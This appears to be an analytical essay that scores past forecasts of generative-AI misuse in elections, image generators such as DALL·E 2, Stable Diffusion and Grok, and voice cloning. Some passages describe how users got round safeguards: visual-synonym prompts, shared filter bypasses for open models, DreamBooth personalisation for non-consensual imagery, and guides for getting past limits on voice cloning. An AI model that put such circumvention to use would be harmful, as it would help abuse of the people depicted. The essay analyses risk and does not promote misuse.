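In September 2024, the question *Will there be a major deepfake scandal* stood at 26% on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. To count, a deepfake had to be made to influence the 2024 presidential election, reach at least 100,000 voters, and still be believed by many people after it had been conclusively debunked, according to the mainstream press. The Biden robocall was too small to count, since it reached an estimated 25,000 voters at most.

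The price later rose to 51%. The market's creator, who uses the name Zen Spam, has a list of markets that marks this one as resolved and shows 51% beside it. That figure appears to be the last price rather than the verdict, because the same list shows 55% beside the question of whether Trump would win a state that Hillary Clinton had won in 2016, and he won Nevada. The Brier score depends on the verdict, which the list doesn't give.

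| Price | Brier score if "No" | Brier score if "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| 51% | 0.26 | 0.24 |

PolitiFact's account of the campaign supports the answer "No". The market had only 46 traders, and its closing price near one half suggests that they couldn't tell how the creator would judge the condition about what "many people" still believed. If so, the price was partly a forecast of the creator's decision.

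The terms of two other Manifold markets made "No" more likely. *AI voice synthesis will be used to fabricate dirt* resolved "No" after a moderator asked traders for counterexamples and nobody produced one that fitted. *Will there be evidence by the end of 2024* required proof that AI had changed the outcome of an election, confirmed by election authorities or independent observers by the end of the year. One trader pointed out that election authorities count votes and don't usually study why people voted as they did. Another trader, or perhaps the same one, noted that credible studies can take up to a year. The market was still at 21% in December, which looks too high because almost no election could have met the terms in time.

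Surveys of experts could supply better forecasts, but the best-known current panel has given little attention to synthetic media. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks AI experts, proven forecasters and members of the public for probabilities. The highlights of its May and June 2026 survey, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), cover catastrophes, cybercrime, authoritarianism and government restrictions on AI models. They mention deepfakes only among the reasons respondents expected more fraud.

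The FBI reported cybercrime losses of nearly $21 billion for 2025. In the cybercrime forecast, the median expert expected $25 billion for 2026 if AI progresses slowly through 2030 and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. The forecast is not much help with deepfakes, because the FBI's total covers every kind of online fraud. It also can't be scored until 2030, when we will know which of the two 2026 figures applies.

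### The elections of 2024

More than half the world's population lived in countries that held major elections in 2024, and many observers had predicted a flood of deepfakes. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case of AI use in that year's elections that the magazine WIRED had collected.

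In 39 of the 78 cases, the maker had not meant to deceive. The most common innocent use was improving campaign material, for instance by translating a speech, which accounted for 19 of the 22 campaigning cases. In Venezuela, journalists used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis used a clone of it to read out what he typed. Of the 39 deceptive cases, four were financial scams that used politicians' faces and 35 were political communication.

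For each deceptive case, they then estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, by hiring a photo editor, a video editor or a voice actor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. One of the supposed AI videos actually featured a hired actor.

This suggests that the marginal harm was small, but the estimate covers one item at a time. Saving a few hundred dollars hardly matters to someone who wants a single robocall, but the savings add up for someone who wants a thousand versions in twenty languages.

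Cheap fakes, misleading media made without AI by cutting, slowing or mislabelling real footage, were far more common than deepfakes. The News Literacy Project, an American education charity, found them seven times as often as AI-generated content in its collection of false claims about the 2024 US election. An Indian fact-checker reviewed roughly ten times as many cheap fakes and conventional edits as deepfakes, and in Bangladesh the ratio was above twenty to one.

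These counts may be biased, because Kapoor and Narayanan decided which cases were deceptive after predicting in 2023 that generative AI would not bring a misinformation apocalypse. But others reached similar conclusions. PolitiFact found that AI had not driven two of the biggest false stories of the campaign's last weeks, including the invented claim about immigrants eating pets. According to The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven’t Destroyed Democracy—Yet*, the BBC conceded after the British election in July that it had not been a deepfake election.

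A more serious problem is that the WIRED collection was incomplete.

| Collection | Coverage | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| WIRED | Elections worldwide, 2024 | 78 |
| German Marshall Fund, a think tank | 2024 elections worldwide, collected from September 2023 | 133 |
| International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body | Elections worldwide, 2024 | 215 |
| Postiglione and colleagues | United States only, May to December 2024 | 231 |

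A single country yielded three times as many deepfakes as WIRED had found worldwide. The counts are not directly comparable, since one WIRED entry may cover several posts, but WIRED's 78 entries were clearly not the total. The missing cases may also differ from the recorded ones. Successful deceptions go undetected, unlike translated speeches, which campaigns have no reason to hide, so the true share of deceptive uses is probably above one half.

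This objection does less to weaken the finding about cheap fakes. Fact-checkers would have had to miss six out of every seven deepfakes, while catching every cheap fake, for the two to have been equally common in the American collection. Some undercounting is likely, but that much seems improbable for material aimed at a mass audience.

### Demand, distribution and the reasons creators give

Kapoor and Narayanan explain the false alarm by separating the supply of misinformation from the demand for it. AI makes false pictures easier to produce, but producing them was already easy. They regard getting the pictures in front of people as the real bottleneck, and AI does not make that easier. People also look for claims that suit their existing views, so they will accept a crude fake they agree with and reject even a flawless one they don't. Extra fakes therefore compete for the attention of the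 same committed partisans and persuade few others.

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made a similar case in 2023, so their argument was a forecast that the 2024 elections could have refuted but did not.

An experiment also provides some support. In the autumn of 2020, researchers presented invented political scandals to 5,724 Americans in several forms, including deepfake video, fake audio, text and a skit by an impersonator. The title of WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* gives the main result. People tended to doubt a scandal when it hurt their party, whatever the evidence. The experiment used fakes from 2020, though, and today's are much better.

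The theory also has gaps, which its authors partly concede. They think it applies best to close races in polarised countries, where both parties already reach their voters and partisans have all the misinformation they want. The theory is also about persuasion, but a fake call that tells people not to vote, or gives the wrong date, can work without changing anyone's political views. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the listener still has to believe that the president is on the line.

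Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, dispute the explanation itself. They interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, two places with heavy online propaganda and national elections in 2024. The Taiwanese interviewees were "defenders" such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. In India the researchers also spoke to "creators", including influencers, advertisers and political consultants.

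The defenders had expected mostly deceptive attacks on candidates, but saw few of them. Indian creators mainly wanted to persuade, and they often made their use of AI obvious, with a label or a cartoonish style, because a hidden fake could bring a lawsuit or ruin a reputation. Many of their pictures flattered a candidate. Daepp and colleagues therefore classify the uses as obvious or hidden, and as promotional or derogatory. The word "deepfake" had led the defenders to focus on hidden, derogatory uses, while most of the activity was of other kinds.

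On this account, the social setting and fear of the consequences restrained creators more than cost or distribution did. Forecasts depend on which restraint is strongest. If distribution is the main limit, better models will change little. But if concern for reputation and the law holds people back, it won't restrain creators who are anonymous, foreign or unafraid.

Daepp and colleagues also found misuse that most forecasts had left out. Propagandists used AI to reword the same message many times so it looked like the work of many people, to tailor messages to narrow audiences, and to work across languages. In Taiwan, defenders worried less about any single lie than about campaigns that make an opinion look more widespread than it is. Such campaigns would be hard to record in an incident database, because there may be no false picture to debunk.

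The Indian creators agreed to be interviewed and received between $100 and $400 for their time. People who make illegal fakes are unlikely to volunteer, and in Taiwan the researchers interviewed no creators. The study is therefore good evidence about why ordinary political professionals avoided deepfakes, but much weaker evidence about covert operators.

### The midterms of November 2026

By the 2026 midterms, American campaigns had lost much of their reluctance to use AI in ads. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, estimated that they had spent more than $137 million on AI-generated or AI-enhanced ads by October, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 elections (Shuham, 2026, *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*). By the end of the campaign, the figure was $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount (Deck, 2026, *Political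 campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Groups affiliated with the Republican Party produced 90% of the ads.

The multiple is so large mainly because the 2024 figure was tiny, as with the IWF's 13 videos. The total also includes ads that AI merely enhanced, so it doesn't measure deception. But many of the ads were close to what forecasters had feared. Most carried no notice to voters that they contained AI material, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). Republican campaigns used AI to show their opponents beside figures such as Hillary Clinton, according to a New York Times article quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026).

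This fits neither explanation well. The Indian creators had made their use of AI obvious to protect their reputations, while many American campaigns ran attacks under their own names without disclosing the use of AI, apparently with little fear of the consequences. That fear evidently varies a great deal between countries and may have faded between 2024 and 2026.

The distribution argument is half confirmed. The Wesleyan researchers had counted just over 220 AI ads by mid-October, so average spending was roughly $620,000 an ad. If a fake costs a few hundred dollars to make without AI, nearly all of that money must have gone on showing the ads to people. Distribution was the expensive part, but a well-funded campaign can buy it. The argument is a good reason to doubt that amateurs with a new video model will swing an election, but it is less reassuring about people who already have an audience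 or can pay for one.

The ads may not have worked. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported for NPR that Republicans lost heavily at every level. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the candidates most targeted with deepfakes, won his Senate race in Texas. He had turned the fakes against his opponent, and one of his own ads carried the line "Made by humans, not AI".

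Election results are poor evidence about advertising. Talarico's victory is consistent with the fakes having cut his margin and with a backlash having helped him. It does rule out the crudest forecast, that many deepfakes would be enough to defeat their target. A small effect would be almost impossible to see in the result but could still decide a race as close as the one in 2020. To measure it, researchers would need something like an experiment in which some districts saw the AI version of an ad and others saw a conventional one.

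The midterms partly vindicated the people who predicted a deluge of political deepfakes in 2024. They were right about the kind of material, but their predictions were about two years early. They also expected deepfakes to change election results, and nobody has shown that this happened. Hwang had also written in 2020 that use would grow as costs fell, but he doubted that the technology would transform propaganda.

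An event similar to the one in the 2018 wager may also have happened by now. In April 2026 Resemble AI (2026), a company that works on synthetic voices and deepfake detection, wrote that a fake video about the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar had received 2.7 million views, well over the two million in the bet, before the broadcaster Euronews debunked it. The company has a commercial interest in alarming cases, and its account does not establish that AI made the video. If AI did make it, the "yes" camp was wrong about the date by more than seven years.

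## Image generators: predicted and actual misuse

The developers of image generators published their own lists of expected misuse, whereas forecasts about political deepfakes came mostly from outsiders. Some of these lists are now more than four years old.

### DALL·E 2, April 2022

In April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL·E 2, a model that could turn written descriptions into realistic pictures and edit existing ones. OpenAI also released a document on the model's "Risks and Limitations". Fawzi's newsletter *DALL·E 2*, written just after the announcement, lists the document's six headings: explicit content; bias and representation; harassment, bullying and exploitation; disinformation and misinformation; economic effects; and copyright and trademarks.

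Only some of these risks are misuse. A model can draw every nurse as a woman, or a designer can lose work, without any user meaning harm. The relevant headings are explicit content, harassment and disinformation. OpenAI didn't rank them or estimate how many cases there would be.

It did explain how each might happen. A user could alter a real photograph much faster than with Photoshop and use the result to bully someone. A user could also get around a filter on violent words by using what OpenAI called a visual synonym. For example, the system would not draw a man with blood on his shirt but would draw one with ketchup on it. Alberto Romero, in an article republished by TOPBOTS, gave fake pictures of burning buildings as an example of disinformation.

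The document's main forecast, quoted in the AI Incident Database, was conditional: "Without sufficient guardrails, models like DALL·E 2 could be used" to make deceptive and otherwise harmful content. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), OpenAI's research paper on the model, similarly argued that the risks depend on the training data, the guardrails, the place of deployment and who has access, which implies a separate forecast for each way of releasing the technology.

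Others were less careful to state the conditions for their predictions. In a launch-week news report in the AI Incident Database, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni worried that tools for forging text, voices, images and video would take disinformation "to new levels".

OpenAI removed sexual and violent pictures from DALL-E 2's training data because, it explained, the model would otherwise learn to make them and might do so even when users hadn't asked for them. It filtered requests and finished pictures, admitted users from a waiting list, and suspended people who kept submitting suspicious prompts. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces*, OpenAI also blocked faces at first, for fear of fraud with fake pictures of celebrities and politicians. It lifted the block once it believed it could stop users from depicting well-known people.

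The filters were imprecise. At launch the system blocked a request for "a pig with the head of a sheep", probably because "pig" and "head" together set off an anti-bullying filter. By July the content policy prohibited eleven categories of material, including anything "political" or "shocking". *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026) reports that the system rejected a request for a crucified pope in the style of Francis Bacon and warned the user that further violations could lead to suspension.

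DALL·E 2's filters also seem to have worked. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the history of AI-made sexual imagery and found no evidence that anyone had used DALL·E 2 to make sexual images of specific people on a large scale. Other researchers did get some sexual content past the filters. The DALL·E 2 entry in the AI Incident Database concerns biased pictures rather than misuse.

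Only OpenAI can read DALL·E 2's logs, so the lack of recorded cases proves little. But Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, describe Reddit users who said they had tried and failed to get pornography out of DALL·E 2 with clever prompts, and that OpenAI had often banned them for it. These reports are anecdotal, and Casper worked on both studies, so the two are not independent. Still, the reports suggest that people wanted to make pornography with DALL·E 2 and that the guardrails stopped them, and what happened that August makes this much more likely.

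### The warning about imitators

OpenAI's document also forecast how other companies might respond. OpenAI wrote that even if the limited preview did no harm itself, it "could motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies". Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) quoted the sentence that spring and asked whether such an acceleration was good.

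Casper and colleagues later accused OpenAI of barely discussing imitators, citing only a passing remark that DALL·E 2 might accelerate both good and bad uses of image generation. This is unfair to the document, since the sentence in Vox is a plain warning about the effect on others. Their complaint still has some force, because more investment could have meant just five more companies with waiting lists and filters. OpenAI did not say that one of the newcomers would release the model itself, which was the important part for a forecast of misuse.

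The investment did come. *AI-generated images, like DALL-E, spark rival brands and controversy* reports that after the announcement, Google and Meta revealed that they had been developing similar systems, and the start-ups behind Midjourney and Stable Diffusion soon opened theirs to the public. Casper and colleagues report that Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, confirmed that DALL·E 2 was a main inspiration. They also argue that a demonstration makes imitation easier to fund even if the developer publishes no technical details, and OpenAI had published many.

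It is harder to tell how much OpenAI's preview contributed. Google and Meta had evidently started before April. Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that some OpenAI researchers were keen to release because "others were catching up". The DALL·E 2 paper cites earlier work by Robin Rombach and colleagues, whose method became the basis of Stable Diffusion. An open image generator would probably have appeared without DALL·E 2, though perhaps not within five months. OpenAI was right that others would invest, but its claim about why they would do so can't be tested.

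### Stable Diffusion, August 2022

Stability AI announced in August 2022 that it would release the weights of Stable Diffusion, first to people who had applied with an email address and a reason. The weights leaked, which made this restriction pointless. Casper and colleagues quote the company's homepage, which described its staff as builders "who care deeply about real-world implications".

The developers did name several kinds of misuse in the model card, a short technical description released with the weights. It prohibited impersonating people without their consent, spreading disinformation and making demeaning pictures. It also prohibited sexual content "without consent of the people who might see it". That wording protects viewers, but the person in the picture, who may never see it, had to rely on the rule about impersonation. A list of prohibited uses is not quite a forecast, but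 it does imply that the developers thought these uses were possible.

Stability AI's testing was less thorough than OpenAI's. Kamachee and colleagues found that the company had run a beta test but had not publicly reported any red teaming for sexual content or for sexual images of real people. The table compares the two models' safeguards, based on accounts by Kamachee and colleagues and by Casper and colleagues.

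| Safeguard | DALL·E 2 | Stable Diffusion 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | OpenAI filtered out sexual images | A weakly filtered web collection with a substantial amount of sexual material |
| Requests | Filter on explicit words and famous names | None that a person running the files had to keep |
| Finished pictures | Filter on OpenAI's servers | Filter that users could switch off |
| Terms of use | OpenAI could suspend an account | A licence that nobody could enforce on downloaded copies |
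| Tests for misuse | Internal tests and outside red teaming | Beta test, with no reported red teaming for sexual images |

Filtering sexual images out of the training data is the most important safeguard, because a model trained on few of them is less able to make them. A filter on requests or finished pictures leaves that ability in place, and anyone who has the model's files can remove the filter. But filtering the training data can have side effects. Vox reported that after OpenAI removed sexual images, DALL·E 2 began to draw fewer women in general.

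Within weeks of the model's release, people were making pornography with it or with versions they had trained further on sexual images. Reddit banned several forums devoted to AI-generated pornography under its rule against non-consensual intimate imagery. Within months, according to Kamachee and colleagues, communities were sharing modified models and ways to bypass the safety measures.

The harm that OpenAI had foreseen for DALL·E 2 came from a competitor's model. The two models could make pictures of similar quality but differed in access and safeguards, which OpenAI's paper had given reason to think would matter. This makes the original forecast easier to score, because it covered models both with and without sufficient guardrails. DALL·E 2 could test only the first part, and Stable Diffusion tested the second four months later. The comparison is not a clean experiment, because Stable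 Diffusion was also free and had different users. But the forecast was about "models like DALL·E 2", which includes Stable Diffusion, and it was right about sexual images.

The document's warnings about sexual images and harassment look like false alarms if we treat them as forecasts about OpenAI's DALL·E 2 alone and judge them by its record.

### From celebrities to private people

The first sexual deepfakes made with Stable Diffusion mostly showed celebrities because the model had learned from captioned pictures on the web, where a film star's name appears beside thousands of photographs. Users could therefore get a recognisable face by including a celebrity's name in a request, but the name of a schoolteacher or a former girlfriend produced someone else's face.

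DreamBooth, a method for teaching an existing image model a new subject, removed this limit in September 2022. The user supplies three to five pictures of the subject, and a short round of extra training ties them to a made-up word. Requests containing that word then produce new pictures of the subject in whatever setting the user describes. Most people use such tools for pets, products and portraits of themselves, but a few photographs from a social media page or a school yearbook were now enough to put a private person into a sexual picture.

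DreamBooth needed a model that users could train further, and DALL·E 2 didn't allow that. Inpainting was an alternative that needed no extra training and only one picture, because the model redraws part of an existing photograph and leaves the rest alone. Programmers then built these methods into simple interfaces and "nudify" apps. Kamachee and colleagues treat the whole set of tools, not DreamBooth alone, as the final breakthrough towards widespread abuse.

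The evidence for the shift in victims is suggestive but rough. ActiveFence, a company that monitors online abuse, reported that the number of discussion threads about making sexual images of private individuals rose by 400% between 2022 and 2023, though this doesn't measure the number of victims. Graphika, which studies online networks, found that 34 providers of synthetic intimate images drew more than 24 million visitors in September 2023, though many visitors may not have made any images. Kamachee and colleagues also cite the rise in AI-linked reports to NCMEC, which cover far more than pictures. None of these figures gives the share of victims who were private people before and after DreamBooth. They do show a large market for a service that is most useful to someone who already has a photograph of the target.

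OpenAI partly anticipated this step. Its heading on harassment and bullying implies that some of the targets would be private people, and it described editing a photograph, a method that abusers later used. But OpenAI was writing about a hosted preview whose users could not retrain the model, and its headings do not cover tools that people would build on someone else's model. Stable Diffusion's list of prohibited uses doesn't cover them either. The paper that introduced DreamBooth, by researchers at Google and Boston University, mentions that malicious people might use its pictures to mislead viewers, but not that they might use them to humiliate the person shown.

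Casper and colleagues described the danger precisely, including the handful of photographs needed, and predicted that targeted harassment would become "easier and easier". They correctly forecast the growth in abuse, but they wrote after DreamBooth was already in use. No one who had published a risk assessment by August 2022 appears to have predicted the arrival of personalisation tools.

This failure to forecast was avoidable. Before these models existed, a Telegram bot sexualised pictures of women using photographs that its users supplied. Anyone who expected offenders to want the same thing from a better model could have seen that the obstacle was that the model couldn't reproduce the victim's face, and that open weights let anyone work on that problem. Nobody could have given the exact date or the name of the method, but a well-informed outsider could have forecast that within a year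 someone would make it easy to add a private person's face.

### The GPT-4o image card, March 2025

OpenAI's next image model, DALL·E 3, reached the public in the autumn of 2023. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) is dated 3 October, and within days people were using the model through Microsoft's Bing to make pictures of cartoon characters in scenes from the attacks of 11 September 2001. One safeguard OpenAI described was ChatGPT's tendency to refuse sensitive requests, which didn't apply to people using Bing. The OECD's incident monitor gives conflicting assessments of the harm. In *Bing Image Creator Used to Generate Offensive 9/11-Themed Content Featuring Cartoon Characters* (2023), the entry for one article classes the pictures as a harm to communities, while the entry for another notes that the article reports no actual harm.

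OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the image generator built into GPT-4o, went further than the DALL·E 2 document by trying to isolate what was new. It names three abilities that create risks earlier models did not: transforming pictures that a user uploads, producing images that look like photographs, and following detailed instructions, including instructions to write legible text. As examples of possible harm, it says users might alter photographs to the detriment of the people in them or obtain diagrams for making weapons.

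OpenAI also relaxed its rule on public figures. It had tried to block every picture of them in the DALL·E models. It now allowed pictures of adult public figures, subject to the general rules on sexual, violent and hateful content, and let them opt out. OpenAI reasoned that a ban also blocked satirical, historical and educational images. It was more cautious about children and did not let users edit realistic photographs of them.

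Unlike the 2022 document, the card contains numbers. OpenAI turned thousands of its outside testers' attempts into an automatic test, and the full system avoided prohibited output in 97.1% of cases. It did so in 93.2% of cases on written prompts meant to resemble real use. The software that enforced the rule on children's photographs recognised 97% of the 1,113 it was tested on and missed about 33.

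Forecasting misuse from these test failure rates would require an estimate of how many people will attempt it, which OpenAI did not give. When the chatbot could also refuse requests, prohibited results on the testers' prompts fell from 4.5% to 2.9%, but refusals of acceptable requests rose from 5.9% to 14.4%.

OpenAI predicted that some users would bully people in ways that "would only be apparent to the intended recipient". For example, a moderator might see nothing wrong with a picture of an empty swing sent to taunt a bereaved parent. The prediction is almost certainly correct, but it can't be scored because no outsider could count such cases.

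The card discusses child safety, artists' styles, public figures, bias, erotic content, violent and hateful imagery, and instructions for crime, but not disinformation or fraud, which the 2022 document covered under a heading. DALL·E 2 had struggled to produce legible text, and when asked for a sign reading "deep learning" it once produced "Diep Deep". A model that could write properly could also forge paperwork. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported figures from AppZen, a company that sells software for checking expenses. AI-made receipts accounted for about 14% of the fraudulent documents it had detected that September, compared with none a year earlier. AppZen has a commercial interest in concern about fraud, and other companies' models could have made some of the receipts. Still, OpenAI had identified the new ability but linked it to weapons diagrams, while expense fraud was easier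 to commit and brought in money immediately.

### Grok, winter of 2025–26

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X, his social network. In the last days of December 2025, large numbers of X users began asking it to edit photographs other people had posted, usually of women, to show the women in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the results as public replies, where the woman and her followers could see them.

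Five months earlier, in August 2025, xAI had introduced an image and video tool with a "spicy" setting for sexual material, and a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America had asked US authorities to investigate. The coalition argued in its letter, which Reuters quoted in January, that xAI was one small step away from a torrent of non-consensual deepfakes. This forecast was much better than the general lists because it named the company, the harm and the change that would cause it, although it gave no number or date.

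Two estimates of the scale appeared in January 2026, and both counted pictures that Grok had posted on X.

| | The New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 9 days | 11 days |
| Images posted by Grok | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| What it counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of anyone |
| Estimate | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million |
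| Share of all images | 41% | 65% |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified a random sample of 20,000 pictures and scaled up the result to a total of three million. With a sample that large, chance could shift the total by only about 1%. The total depends far more on the definition used. The group counted realistic pictures of people in swimwear or underwear, without checking whether a picture began as a photograph of a real person or whether that person had agreed. Some of the three million pictures therefore showed invented people, or users who had edited pictures of themselves. The group also estimated that 23,000 images appeared to show children. That corresponds to about 100 pictures in the sample, so chance alone could make the estimate a fifth too high or too low, and judging age from a picture adds further error.

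Even if only one in ten of the 1.8 million images reported by the New York Times showed a real woman who had not consented, that would have been 20,000 a day.

xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, on 9 January. Five days later X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers as well. Indonesia and Malaysia had by then blocked the chatbot temporarily. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January and the European Commission followed on 26 January. Both wanted to know, among other things, whether X had assessed the risks before it changed the service. A published assessment would have been the natural place for a pre-release forecast.

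Kamachee and colleagues trace most AI-made intimate imagery to a few open-weight models with weak safeguards, and the evidence up to 2025 supports them. The Grok episode complicates this lesson from Stable Diffusion, because Grok ran on xAI's own servers. xAI could monitor every request and change the rules at any time, and it eventually did change them. Hosting a model gives the developer the power to prevent misuse, so a forecaster also has to judge whether the developer will use that power.

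Grok also combined steps that had been separate. Someone who used a "nudify" app had to find the app, upload a photograph and then find an audience. On X, the photograph, the tool and the audience were in the same place, and other users learned from the public replies what to ask for. A risk assessment limited to what the model could draw would have shown few capabilities that the apps lacked.

### Harms that forecasters underestimated and overestimated

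Nearly every list of predicted misuses included sexual images of private people, at least by implication, but forecasters seldom treated them as the main danger. OpenAI and Stability AI gave no numbers in 2022, so their forecasts can't strictly be called too low, but developers' actions show that they underestimated this harm. Stability AI reported no tests for it, and xAI let users edit strangers' photographs three years after abusers had shown how they would use such a tool.

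Outsiders shared the bias toward misinformation. Casper and colleagues complained in 2022 that politicians and researchers often concentrated on misinformation, which threatens people in power, while police told the victims of sexual deepfakes to "go offline". *Text to Image Generation and its disinformation potential* (2023), published by the Greek fact-checking site Ellinika Hoaxes, has the same focus in its title.

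Forecasters overestimated disinformation, at least in the short run. People did make false pictures of events, and some deceived many viewers. But cheap fakes, made without AI, outnumbered deepfakes in 2024, which shows that most propagandists had little need for a new model. Cheap fakes are no substitute for someone who wants a sexual picture of a particular colleague, and before 2022 a convincing one took time or skill to make. The new models made that task easier by a much larger margin, and the size of that margin was a better guide to misuse than the seriousness of the harm.

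| Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022: without sufficient guardrails, models like DALL·E 2 could produce harmful content | Little recorded misuse of DALL·E 2, but widespread sexual deepfakes with Stable Diffusion | Hit on the kind of harm, through another company's model |
| OpenAI, 2022: the preview could lead others to invest | Rival generators opened within months, though several were already in development | Hit on the investment; the cause is not testable |
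| Etzioni, 2022: forgery tools could take disinformation to new levels | Many fakes, but cheap fakes remained far more common in 2024 | False alarm on scale up to 2024 |
| Stable Diffusion's model card, 2022: users must not impersonate people without consent | Sexual images of celebrities, then of private people | Hit on impersonation, but with no estimate of size |
| Risk documents of 2022: no mention of tools for adding a private person's face | DreamBooth and similar tools spread from September 2022 | Miss |
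| OpenAI, 2025: some bullying will be apparent only to its target | Outsiders cannot recognise the cases | Not testable |
| OpenAI, 2025: no mention of forged receipts among the risks of legible text | AppZen reported a sharp rise in AI-made receipts | Miss |
| Consumer Federation of America's coalition, 2025: xAI is one small step from a torrent of non-consensual deepfakes | Between 1.8 and 3 million sexualised images in under two weeks, an unknown share of them non-consensual | Hit |

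## Voice cloning: predicted and actual misuse

Abusers could target private people once a handful of photographs was enough to make a sexual deepfake. Voice cloning, in which a model generates speech in a particular person's voice, went through a similar change. Developers used to train a speech synthesiser on hours of recordings of one speaker, so it was hard to copy anyone who had not spent days in a studio. By January 2023, a model could clone a voice from a few seconds of speech.

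The newer models learn from many speakers in advance and need only a short sample of a new one. OpenAI's Voice Engine was trained on recordings and their transcripts to predict the sounds a speaker is likely to make for a given text. To clone a voice, it starts with random noise and removes it step by step until the result resembles the person in the sample. Microsoft's VALL-E turns speech into a sequence of codes and predicts the next ones, much as a language model predicts words. Neither model needs further training to copy a new person, and a voicemail greeting may contain enough speech.

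Three developers had such models by the start of 2023. ElevenLabs opened its model to the public, while OpenAI and Microsoft held theirs back.

### ElevenLabs opens to everyone

ElevenLabs is a start-up founded by a former Google engineer and a former strategist at the software company Palantir. In announcing its public test on 23 January 2023, the company promoted narration for books, newsletters and news, and offered voice cloning from samples "as short as 5 seconds", but did not mention misuse or describe any safeguards (ElevenLabs, 2023).

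Almost all of ElevenLabs' users had little reason to abuse its voice tool. Co-founder Mati Staniszewski said in *Synthetic Speech Startup ElevenLabs Raises $2M for AI Voices With Context-Relevant Emotion* (2023) that they were making content such as YouTube videos, newsletters and books. The company already had about 500 users and another 5,000 people on a waiting list.

The company seems to have opened the tool to everyone the following weekend. On Sunday 29 January, six days after the announcement, users of the message board 4chan posted abusive clips that imitated celebrities' voices. Joseph Cox, who first reported the story for Vice's technology site Motherboard, described an imitation of the actor Emma Watson reading from *Mein Kampf* and one of the podcaster Ben Shapiro making racist remarks about a congresswoman. Cox was not certain which software had made the clips, but one 4chan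 post linked to ElevenLabs, and the company acknowledged an "increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases".

The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* reports that 4chan had guides to collecting voice samples and getting around the limits on free use. The Verge's reporters also cloned Joe Biden's voice and made it announce an invasion of Russia. *AI Voice Cloning Tool Misused for Deepfake Hate Speech and Fraud* (2023), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, also lists fraud as a harm, but neither Cox nor The Verge reported a case of it.

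On Monday ElevenLabs said it could trace any clip to the user who had made it. It was considering asking for payment details or identity documents, or checking every cloning request by hand. By Wednesday it had decided to stop free users from cloning voices, ban accounts reported for harmful content and build a tool to detect AI-made speech. The first two measures needed no new research, so the company could have introduced them at launch. The company released the detector in June, when ElevenLabs (2023) also announced that it had passed a million users.

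Staniszewski explained in TechTarget's *ElevenLabs and the risks of voice-generating AI* that consent is hard to check because the usual method is to have the speaker read out particular words, and a computer can generate those words too. ElevenLabs later added a check of this kind anyway.

### Voice Engine and VALL-E

OpenAI first built Voice Engine in late 2022, before ElevenLabs opened. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the model has powered ChatGPT's spoken replies since September 2023 and a programming interface with six preset voices since November 2023. OpenAI withheld from general release only the ability to copy a voice supplied by the user, which a small group of partners began testing in late 2023.

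The public learned of that ability in March 2024 from OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024). OpenAI warned that imitating real speakers was seriously risky, especially with elections due that year. It recommended that banks stop using voices to verify customers and that the public learn about deceptive AI content. It gave no numbers or dates and did not mention callers who pose as a relative in trouble.

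OpenAI set two conditions for any broad release. Developers should verify that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice, and keep a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. The list would protect celebrities and politicians, whose recordings are widely available, but everyone else would have to rely on the consent check.

In December 2025 OpenAI widened access to cloning under the name Custom Voices, though Salama (2025) wrote in *Updates for developers building with voice* that it was still only for "eligible customers". That restriction remained in autumn 2026. OpenAI's instructions to developers require a recording of the speaker reading a fixed sentence of consent, in a voice that matches the sample. The instructions do not mention a no-go list, although OpenAI may use one without saying so. A fraudster could try to fake the consent recording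 with a rival's tool, but would first have to get access through OpenAI's sales team.

Microsoft's *VALL-E Family*, a web page on VALL-E 2, the successor to the original model, warns that the model could be used to fool systems that identify people by voice or to impersonate a specific speaker. It says real-world use would require a procedure to ensure that the speaker approves and a model that detects synthetic speech. Microsoft reports that on two standard collections of recordings, VALL-E 2's speech scored better than the real recordings for accuracy, naturalness and similarity to the speaker. In July 2026 the company still had no plans to put the model into a product.

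Microsoft does, however, sell voice cloning through the "personal voice" service on its cloud platform, Azure, to customers who provide a recorded statement of consent.

| | ElevenLabs | OpenAI, Voice Engine | Microsoft, VALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample needed | 5 seconds | 15 seconds | 3 seconds in the shortest demonstrations |
| Harms named | None at launch | Election deception, fooling bank voice checks, use of a voice without consent | Fooling voice identification, impersonation |
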